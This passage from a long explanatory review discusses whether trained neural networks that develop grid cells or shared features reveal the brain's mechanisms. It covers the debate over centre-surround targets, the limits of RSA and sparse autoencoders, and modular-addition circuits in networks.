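In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network trained to output the activity of simulated place cells. They wrote that such patterns emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate". However, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. When the simulated animal walked out of the training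 room, the units usually kept the values they had at the boundary.

### How the choice of target can supply the answer

Sorscher's team obtained much more regular hexagons by making two changes. Their units could not have negative activity, and their simulated place cells had a centre-surround shape like that of many retinal cells, with inhibition in a ring around an excited middle. The team had already presented a mathematical account of such patterns in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). It concerns the target, which is the output that training teaches the network to produce. Researchers have to decide how the target will encode position, and this choice can determine the pattern in the following way:

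1. Compare the target activity at every pair of positions. With identical, evenly spread place cells, the similarity depends only on the distance between the positions.
2. A unit helps most to reproduce the targets if its activity follows their largest direction of variation, or top principal component.
3. When similarity depends only on distance, the principal components are waves across the floor, like evenly spaced stripes. The shape of the place cells determines which wavelength is strongest.
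4. Waves of the strongest wavelength can run in any direction, so many mixtures of them reproduce the targets equally well. The ban on negative activity favours one of these mixtures, which is a triangular lattice.

The third step decides whether there will be a lattice at all. Let *k* be a wave's frequency across the floor, with *k* = 0 standing for uniform activity. For a place cell shaped like a plain bell curve of width *σ<sub>E</sub>*, the strength of each wave depends on

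$$\tilde p(k) = e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}$$

which is largest at *k* = 0, so the best pattern is no pattern. Now subtract a wider bell curve of width *σ<sub>I</sub>*, scaled so that the inhibition exactly balances the excitation:

$$\tilde p(k) = e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

This is zero at *k* = 0 and has its peak at

$$k_*^2 = \frac{2}{\sigma_I^2-\sigma_E^2}\,\ln\frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_E^2}$$

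When the target has widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the strongest wave repeats about every 78 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles this to about 157. Choosing the target's shape therefore also sets the spacing of the lattice.

The fourth step favours triangles because a triangular pattern has less negative activity to remove. Two equal waves at right angles add up to 2 where their crests meet and −2 where their troughs meet. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another can add up to 3 where their crests meet, but their sum never falls below −1.5.

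None of these steps involves movement. Sorscher and colleagues found the same hexagons in a network that received no information about movement and did no path integration, and they acknowledge that grid cells alone don't imply path integration. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space.

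### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained over 11,000 networks in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, activation function, training algorithm and target. A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry.

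Most networks learned to path integrate, but few met even this lenient standard for grid cells. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or plain bell-shaped place cells did not develop them. Lattices appeared when networks were trained on a particular centre-surround target, a "difference of softmaxes". A softmax scales the activities of all the target units so that they add to 1, and subtracting one softmax from another nearly produces the balance between excitation and inhibition described above. Earlier papers had reported using a simpler difference of bell curves with equal heights, but their code used softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as the papers described it, no grids appeared.

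Even targets that should have worked according to the theory usually failed. In a dense search of such targets, only one of 1,086 runs produced patterns more grid-like than those from the softmax target, and two repeats of that run with different random starts did not. When lattices did appear, their spacing followed the width of the target, and almost every network had one module rather than several. Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and often more than one field each. Giving the simulated place cells these features left navigation as accurate as before but eliminated the grid cells.

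The low success rate by itself is not strong evidence against the path integration account. The share of networks with grid cells depends on which settings researchers include, and Schaeffer's team concentrated on settings close to those already known to work. Dorrell and Whittington also point out that a brain could use the rare settings that produce grids. A stronger objection is that the successful target did not improve path integration and does not resemble real place cells, so the only reason to choose it is that it produces grids.

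### The reply and later results

Sorscher and several colleagues replied in November 2022. According to their critics' paper, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that their theory already covered the new results. They also reported that grids persist when the width of the target changes, and that plain bell-shaped targets can produce lattices too.

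Schaeffer's team answered that the reply had tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and that grids often disappeared at widths between 8 and 20 centimetres. The lattices from bell-shaped targets were square and came from a different, more complex network. They depended on a high learning rate, a particular training algorithm and dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. Without these choices the lattices disappeared, but the network could still path integrate.

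The two sides disagree more about how to describe the networks than about the networks themselves. Centre-surround outputs are described as essential in the short summary of Sorscher's 2023 paper, but its highlights include only path integration and non-negative activity. Someone who read only the highlights would misunderstand what produced the grids. The two sides also disagree about biology. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

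Later work gives path integration a more limited role than the early papers did, which presented it as the explanation of the hexagons. According to Dorrell and Whittington, models that encode only position can produce hexagons, but the lattices are rotated relative to one another, often by 30 degrees. Requiring path integration lines them up, as in a real module, so path integration helps explain why grid cells form aligned groups.

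Having several modules requires a further condition. The training objective must stop rewarding a network for separating positions that it already distinguishes well. One way to do this is to give each pair of positions a penalty of

$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where *d* is the distance between their activity patterns. Increasing *d* from 0 to *σ* cuts the penalty from 1 to 0.61, while going from 3*σ* to 4*σ* cuts it only from 0.011 to 0.0003. The network therefore gains most from separating positions it still confuses. Dorrell and Whittington call this a nonlinear objective. They calculated which code is best when neurons are scarce and cannot have negative activity:

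| Requirement | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| Encode position | Place cells with one field | Place cells with several scattered fields |
| Encode position and path integrate | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

If neurons outnumber the positions to distinguish, single-field place cells are best in all four cases, so a limited number of neurons is also part of the explanation.

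This table changes one requirement at a time, which is close to what the "evolution in silico" argument needs. Results from networks now support it as well. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues obtained several grid-cell modules without any place-cell targets, by training networks to path integrate and to keep the codes for different positions apart. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network that predicts its next sensory observation from distorted earlier ones and its own movements. Grid and place cells develop together, although place cells dominate in some settings.

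Still, no model reproduces everything. Rats also have cells that fire on a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction. In hand-designed models, these cells shift activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves, and measured connections in the brain are consistent with this. Standard trained networks instead shift activity using units that respond in bands.

### A sufficient cause and the actual cause

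Grid cells raise the same problem as V1's edge filters, because more than one objective could produce them. Even if path integration with a few biological limits is enough to produce grid cells, something else may have produced them in mammals. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete add that one objective can have several good solutions, so a brain and a network may have different ones.

A property can also be a by-product. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared some traits of organisms to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on arches. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin warned that biologists make a similar mistake when they assume that every trait is an adaptation, because even a useful trait may have begun as a side effect.

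Some artificial grid cells may be by-products in this sense. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies in which band-like units did the path integration and the networks could do it without their grid units. The grid units appeared because the training target favored them. Sorscher and colleagues, however, found that switching off the most grid-like units greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off the least grid-like ones had little effect. This doesn't fully settle the question, because removing units can spoil a network's output even if other units do the integrating.

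The evidence from animals is better. In a 2018 study by Mariana Gil and colleagues, removing a type of receptor from part of the mouse brain disrupted grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. This suggests that mice use grid cells for path integration, though it doesn't show that evolution favoured the cells for that reason.

### Different ways of searching

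Networks and brains also reach their solutions differently. Training usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network to reduce its error on one stated objective. Natural selection has no such error signal. Inherited variants spread when their carriers leave more offspring, which depends on everything the animal does, and every intermediate form has to survive. Development then builds a brain from inherited genes through local chemical signals and neural activity, partly before the animal has any experience of the world.

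These searches can favour different solutions to the same problem. Even changing the gradient method removed the square lattices in the networks of Schaeffer's team. Repeating network experiments with simulated selection, as in the work on eyes, would show whether a result depends on gradient descent. Development could also be a rival explanation for the modules. In 2025 Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete showed that modules can arise from local interactions between neurons and smooth changes in their properties across the tissue. If real modules form that way, selection for an efficient code may not be needed to explain them.

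Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, think the similarity between evolution and learning matters more than the differences. They describe evolution as blind fitting, which adapts organisms to their surroundings without grasping the underlying rules. They argue that brains and artificial networks learn in a similarly mindless way, by adjusting huge numbers of connections to fit huge numbers of examples. A cubic millimetre of cortex has about 50,000 neurons with perhaps 6,000 adjustable connections each, or 300 million in all.

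This view partly supports the "evolution in silico" argument, since two systems fitted to the same world may well come to share properties. But Hasson and colleagues also warn that people mistake the results of such fitting for elegant design principles, when they reflect the fitting process and the structure of the world. Thompson adds that feeling that one understands something is not evidence that the explanation is true. Deriving hexagons from centre-surround targets is satisfying and largely explains why the networks have them, but it explains the brain's hexagons only if the brain has something like those targets.

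Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, are more hopeful about general principles. They argue that researchers can often predict what single neurons respond to from a task and a few biological limits, such as non-negative firing and limited energy. A network without such limits can spread two variables over two neurons in countless equivalent mixtures, but under these limits, giving each neuron one variable can use the least energy. Grid cells are one of their main examples, but they say their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", particularly for vision, where researchers often don't know what the task is.

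### Checks on the inference

If researchers keep changing a network's objective, target and settings until it has grid cells, they act like the outer loop of simulated evolution, with resemblance to the brain as the measure of fitness. The network's stated objective then explains only part of why the grid cells appeared. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete think it highly unlikely that such networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells if neuroscientists had not already found them.

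The preregistration that Kanwisher and colleagues recommend would limit this freedom. For a large sweep of networks, researchers would publish the range of settings, the measure of the property and the threshold for success, and then report every run. They would need to include networks trained on other tasks, because the evidence depends on a comparison. If *G* is the property, and *A* and *B* are two constraints that might have produced it, then

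$$\frac{P(A\mid G)}{P(B\mid G)} = \frac{P(G\mid A)}{P(G\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose that 60% of networks trained under *A* develop the property, compared with 6% under *B*. Finding the property in a brain then multiplies the odds of *A* relative to *B* by ten. If the figures are 60% and 55%, the finding barely changes them. The calculation assumes that brains are about as likely as networks to develop the property under each constraint, which no sweep of networks can establish.

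Successful predictions made before the measurement are another kind of evidence. The hand-designed models of grid cells implied that two cells in a module should keep the same relationship in every room and even during sleep, and later recordings confirmed this. Fitting existing recordings is a much weaker test. In the 2023 study, Sorscher and colleagues' network predicted the responses of 778 rat neurons nearly as well as the neurons of other rats did. Artificial cells with random patterns also did nearly as well, although they matched the recordings only in their averages and correlations.

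Comparing species can show whether a property occurs where the proposed constraint does. Researchers have found grid cells in mice, rats and bats, but these mammals may have inherited them from a common ancestor, so the three cases don't count as independent confirmations. Fruit flies are more informative because they are only distantly related to mammals. They track their heading with a ring of neurons that works much as the hand-designed models propose, which suggests the task itself favours this solution. Movement in three dimensions is a harder test. Most theories predict that the firing fields of grid cells will form a regular, densely packed lattice, but recordings from bats and rats show irregularly scattered fields.

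Finally, researchers can change an animal's experience, much as they change a network's training data. Cueva and Wei suggested checking whether rats raised in a single square room develop square lattices, as their networks did. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind on faces, using monkeys that had never seen a face because their keepers wore masks. The monkeys lacked the usual face-selective brain areas but had areas selective for other categories.

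This fits the networks in which separate processing of faces developed through training, and it also shows that individual experience matters in a real brain, which the networks can't show. It doesn't show whether seeing faces is enough or whether an animal must also learn to tell them apart. The face networks of Dobs and colleagues showed the inversion effect only after they were trained to tell faces apart. Evolution may also have prepared the cortex to develop face areas once an animal sees faces, and raising animals differently can't change what they inherit.

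## Whether shared representations imply shared mechanisms

The networks with grid-like units suggest that two systems can share a pattern of activity without sharing the steps that produce it. How often this happens matters to anyone who wants to learn how a brain or a second network works by analyzing one network.

Most similarity scores cover only one of the four levels at which systems can match, similarity structure. Evidence about the other three comes mainly from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers look for features and circuits, which are groups of units whose connections carry out one part of a computation.

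### Features that recur

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues suggested that different networks form the same features and circuits when they learn similar tasks. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), Olah's team found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in the early layers of many image networks, with analogous circuits producing them. A high-low frequency detector responds where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as often happens at the edge of an object against a blurred background.

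Mice may have something similar. In 2023, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported neurons in mouse V1 that respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their visual field and, in another part, to a texture regardless of its exact position. In natural pictures, the border between the two parts tended to fall where fine detail met coarse detail. The team found these preferences with a network fitted to the neurons, then confirmed them by showing the predicted images to mice. This is evidence for a shared feature, but the team did not trace the connections that produce it.

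Matches between individual neurons are rare in language models. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same text.

Single units may be the wrong thing to count, however. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction of activity, an arrangement called superposition. Each unit then takes part in several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It describes a layer's activity *x* with a long list of numbers *z*, almost all of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds *x* from the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

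$$\|x - \mathrm{dec}(z)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. Each position in *z* is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The full set of features is the autoencoder's dictionary.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a single dictionary trained to rebuild the activity of several vision models. Some of its features were common to the models, from colours and textures to parts and whole objects, while others were specific to one model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) did the same with four language models, after converting their activity into a common space. The dictionary also worked on a fifth model that was not used in its training. For 590 candidate features, the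 paper compared the inputs that activated the feature most in different models. The median overlap was 0.569, equivalent to two lists of 100 inputs having about 73 in common. But the conversion had already made the models' activity more alike, so the overlap may reflect similarity created by the conversion as much as similarity the models had on their own.

The method can also make models appear to agree. Dhimoila and colleagues explain that a "crosscoder" adds together contributions from all the models to produce one list of features, so the list is shared by construction. The part of the crosscoder that reads a single model often fails to produce matching features by itself.

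A more basic problem is that the dictionaries are unstable. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model's activity, changing only the random initialization, and for one large dictionary only about 30% of the features recurred. Results vary by layer and model. In a network trained on molecules, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that a larger dictionary recovered over 80% of a smaller one's features almost exactly in early layers, but one-to-one matches were less common in other layers. More data may not solve this, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary can function well without reproducible features. Because dictionaries for the same network can differ, a difference between the dictionaries for two networks is weak evidence that the networks themselves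 differ.

### One function, many codes

Similarity scores can go wrong in the other direction too, by making identical functions look different. Consider a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. It turns an input *x* into hidden activity *W*₁*x*, and then into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any reversible table *A*, someone can replace *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹ without changing the output:

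$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1) = W_2W_1$$

Suppose a network has two hidden units and outputs their sum, and let *A* = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first unit's activity by ten and leaves the second unchanged. The new output weights are then 0.1 and 1.

| Input | Hidden activity before | Hidden activity after | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Q | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
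| R | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 |

The P–Q distance grows from 1 to 10 and the Q–R distance from 3.2 to 10.4, while the P–R distance stays at 3, so P's closest neighbour changes from Q to R. The two versions compute exactly the same function, but the RSA score between them is −0.39.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible error on a task. Many of these solutions allow nearly any hidden code. In one example, they arranged the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers. They call such codes task-agnostic. Other solutions, which keep the weights or the hidden activity small, have task-specific codes, where the training data completely determine how similar the codes for different inputs are.

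The type of code affected similarity scores more than the function the network computed. A task-agnostic code often predicted another network's activity well even when the two networks computed different functions, because it also carried information that its own task didn't need. RSA scores for task-agnostic codes varied unpredictably across equivalent sets of weights. RSA was reliable only for task-specific codes, and even then two kinds of task-specific code for the same function did not match perfectly.

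Real networks often do have codes that reflect their task, so something must favour them. Braun and colleagues show that, in linear networks, good performance on new data isn't enough, and neither is robustness to noisy inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights is. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the average extra error is proportional to

$$\|H\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + c$$

where *H* is the table of hidden activity for all inputs and *c* is the same for every solution. In the example with P, Q and R, the first two terms add up to 12 before the change and about 110 after it. The stretched network gives the same answers but is much easier to disturb.

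Braun and colleagues took a nonlinear network trained to read handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer for any training image. Brains and artificial networks may still be under pressure to use task-specific codes, because the strength of connections in a brain fluctuates and engineers commonly penalise large weights. This pressure would make similarity scores more informative than the elephant experiment suggests, but Braun and colleagues caution that researchers need to justify assuming it in each case.

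### Large signals and important signals

Even without such deliberate changes, a network's strongest signals may not be the most important ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes a network that received 32 zeros and ones and had to answer two questions. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs.

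*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that answered an easy question and a hard one from the same layer, using the same kind of final step. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature only about 5%. When the researchers kept only the two largest principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

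An intervention showed that the small signal mattered just as much. The researchers calculated the average difference in the layer's activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted that difference. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answer about the other feature. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activity.

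Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features can also be computed in several ways. To check whether exactly one of two entries is 1, a network can test for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate signals. According to RSA, the codes of networks trained on the same hard tasks were therefore less similar to each other than to those of networks trained on easier tasks, which could not solve the hard ones at all.

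Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this bias could help explain why such different vision models match the brain about equally well, since their scores may mostly reflect simple features that every model learns. If each brain carries out some important computations in its own way, a model could lack them and still predict one brain as well as another brain does. The bias isn't always towards the simplest feature, however. In one experiment, ordinary convolutional networks and networks with shortcut connections between layers both learned colour first, but the ordinary networks represented colour most strongly, while those with shortcuts favoured shape.

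Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so the quantities it works with are unreadable at every step. The method is usually too slow to be practical. Lampinen and colleagues think that similar practical limits may push brains and networks towards simpler codes, which would make their resemblance more meaningful.

### Addition on a clock

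Whether networks share an algorithm is easiest to study on a task that researchers understand completely. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In modular addition, networks learn this kind of sum for the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, with *p* often 59 or 113, and without being told that the numbers have an order. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart and found that it used rotations:

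1. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and the whole number *k* determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie.
2. It combines the points for *a* and *b* into a point at the sum of their angles, using identities such as cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

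On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.994. On a circle with *k* = 17, the same wrong answer scores −0.24. The network adds the scores from several circles, which makes the right answer stand out.

Chughtai and colleagues extended this account to other groups, which are sets of elements that combine by fixed rules. One example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after another. They found that networks assign each element *a* a small matrix *ρ*(*a*), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The score for answer *c* is then

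$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. For clock arithmetic the matrices are rotations, and this becomes twice the cosine in step 3.

In a network that Chughtai and colleagues trained on permutations, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Removing everything else did not hurt its performance, but erasing the products of one family from the hidden layer made it worse than guessing. They found the same algorithm in networks with two architectures, trained on seven mathematical groups. But when they trained networks from 50 random starting points with the same data and architecture, the networks differed in which families they used and how many. They conclude that networks share general principles ("weak universality") but not specific features and circuits ("strong universality").

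Such conclusions also depend on how researchers describe a network. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), later work on networks trained on rearrangements described their circuits in terms of cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, instead of matrix products. The paper itself concerns modular multiplication, for which earlier researchers had found no simple set of frequencies. The pattern becomes clear if each number is replaced by an exponent, because multiplication then becomes addition, which the network can do with a clock. For *p* = 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ after subtracting multiples of 7. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 after subtracting multiples of 7. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5.

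### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported a clearer case of two algorithms for one task. Some of their networks used Nanda's rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. Others put the numbers on the same kind of circle but then took the midpoint between the two points and worked out which "slice" of the circle it was in. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, whereas this "Pizza" algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers can compute easily. The scores for each answer are

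$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza's score makes the answer less certain when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. In a typical Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one input affect how much weight another receives. As the team strengthened it, networks switched quite abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles, so neither accuracy nor the circular arrangement would have distinguished them.

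Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They looked at the total input to each hidden unit before its nonlinear step, which is well described by

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

where *θ<sub>a</sub>* and *θ<sub>b</sub>* are the angles of the two numbers, and the shifts *φ* vary from unit to unit. If the two shifts are equal, the activity of a group of such units forms a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. If they are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and flattening that torus in a particular way gives the disc. Both the Pizza and the Clock network that Zhong's team had published formed discs. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures had almost the same distribution of shifts. A network that received the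 two numbers side by side, without first adding their codes, formed a torus instead.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a common description of how networks do this task, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the only whole number from 0 to 34 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 and remainder 2 when divided by 7 is 23. In their account, each group of units similarly narrows down the answer approximately, and the groups together determine it.

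This is a good case for a shared algorithm at an abstract level, but it does not make the networks identical. Zhong and colleagues had measured how the output responds to small changes in the codes for *a* and *b*. The responses to *a* and *b* were 99% similar in their Pizza network but only 33% similar in their Clock network, so some later step probably differs even if the first layer's geometry is the same. Not all networks use circles, either. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular codes as a robust finding across studies, yet only 34% of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' study met its strict standard for circular codes.

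Networks can also spread the same algorithm over different numbers of units. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an effective count of units, calculated like effective dimension but with the overall size of each unit's outgoing weights in place of the variances. If 128 of 256 units have equal weights and the rest have none, the count is 128. Standard training produced a count of about 154 out of 256, and equalising the strength of the learning signal each unit received raised it to 254. Both networks used rotations, but the spread-out one was more robust to the random loss of units, while the concentrated one learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by bringing idle units into use. Two systems can therefore share an algorithm and still respond differently to damage and new tasks.

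### Comparing dynamics

Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves, so their algorithm lies in how the activity changes over time. Suppose that a linear network multiplies its state by a table *M* at each step. Stretching the state with *A*, as in the example with P, Q and R, changes the rule to

$$z_{t+1} = (AMA^{-1})\,z_t$$

The new table has the same eigenvalues as *M*, and these determine how fast each pattern of activity grows, fades or oscillates. The distances between states have changed, but the dynamics are equivalent.

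*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* found that trained networks often had the same underlying dynamics, even though their representations clustered by architecture. For example, networks with different architectures that were trained to remember the positions of three switches developed eight stable states, one for each combination of positions, with similar transitions between them.

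Activity can also look the same when the dynamics differ. Suppose one unit keeps its current level of activity without any input, and that level is 1. A second unit loses half its activity at each step, but an outside signal adds 0.5, so it also stays at 1. An experimenter could not tell them apart by recording this steady activity. If the experimenter pushes both up to 2, the first stays there, while the second falls to 1.5, then 1.25, and gradually returns to 1.

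In 2023, Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis, which estimates the rules by which each system's activity changes over time and compares them. It recognised networks with similar dynamics even when the geometry of their activity differed, and it distinguished systems whose activity followed similar paths under different rules. Like any method based on recordings, it can work only if the activity varies enough to reveal those rules.

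### Tests of a shared mechanism

*On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (2019) holds that a mechanistic explanation must allow accurate manipulation of the system. One way to apply this standard to two systems is to make matching changes in both. Researchers would first use ordinary inputs to fit a linear map *T* from one system's activity to the other's. They would then shift the first system's activity by some amount *v*, shift the second's by *Tv*, and check whether the outputs change equally:

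$$\Delta y_1(v) \approx \Delta y_2(Tv)$$

The two linear networks with an RSA score of −0.39 pass this test. Raising the first hidden unit by 1 in the original network raises the output by 1. The matching change in the stretched network is to raise that unit by 10, which also raises the output by 1 because the unit's output weight is 0.1.

Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark for sparse autoencoders that relies partly on interventions, which test whether features found in one model have the expected effects in another. To check the benchmark's scores against human judgement, they showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature in one model and asked them to choose between two sets of pictures from the other. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times higher for features with good scores than for features from autoencoders trained without pressure to align.

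Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions, too, can miss a weak but important signal, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with methods such as principal component analysis. A strong intervention can also mask other contributions and make one mechanism look like the only one.

Errors are another kind of evidence about mechanisms. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their networks to a single circle each, the Pizza network's accuracy fell from perfect to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, as one would expect if it relied on midpoints. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Unusual inputs can also reveal weaknesses in a network that otherwise performs perfectly, and model metamers are one systematic way to find such inputs.

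Matched interventions are much harder in brains, but brain injuries are a rough substitute. After an injury, some people can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise most objects, much like the networks that Dobs and colleagues lesioned. This suggests that brains and networks divide the work similarly, but injuries rarely follow the boundaries of a brain area, and the similarity is weak evidence that the steps within each part are the same.

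### Carrying a finding from one model to another

Interpretability researchers often study small networks in the hope that their findings will apply to larger ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a case in which this partly worked. Like the small networks, the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses circles to add, including when it works with months, weekdays and hours. But it reuses one decimal mechanism for all of them, with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Someone who knew only the small networks might have expected a circle with 12 positions for months and another with 7 for weekdays.

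The networks shared the general idea of the algorithm but differed in its details. Many findings are likely to generalise only this far, given how much networks that learned the same task varied in which matrices they used and how many units were active. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that analysing a single network isn't enough to understand how others produce the same behaviour.

A finding in one model is best treated as a prediction about other models. If a feature seems to control an answer in one model, researchers can look for its counterpart in a second, predict how changing it should affect the answer, and then make the change. Finding a feature with the same label is not enough to confirm the prediction, because that feature may have no effect on the output. If researchers find no counterpart, the second model may still have one that a different sparse autoencoder might have found.
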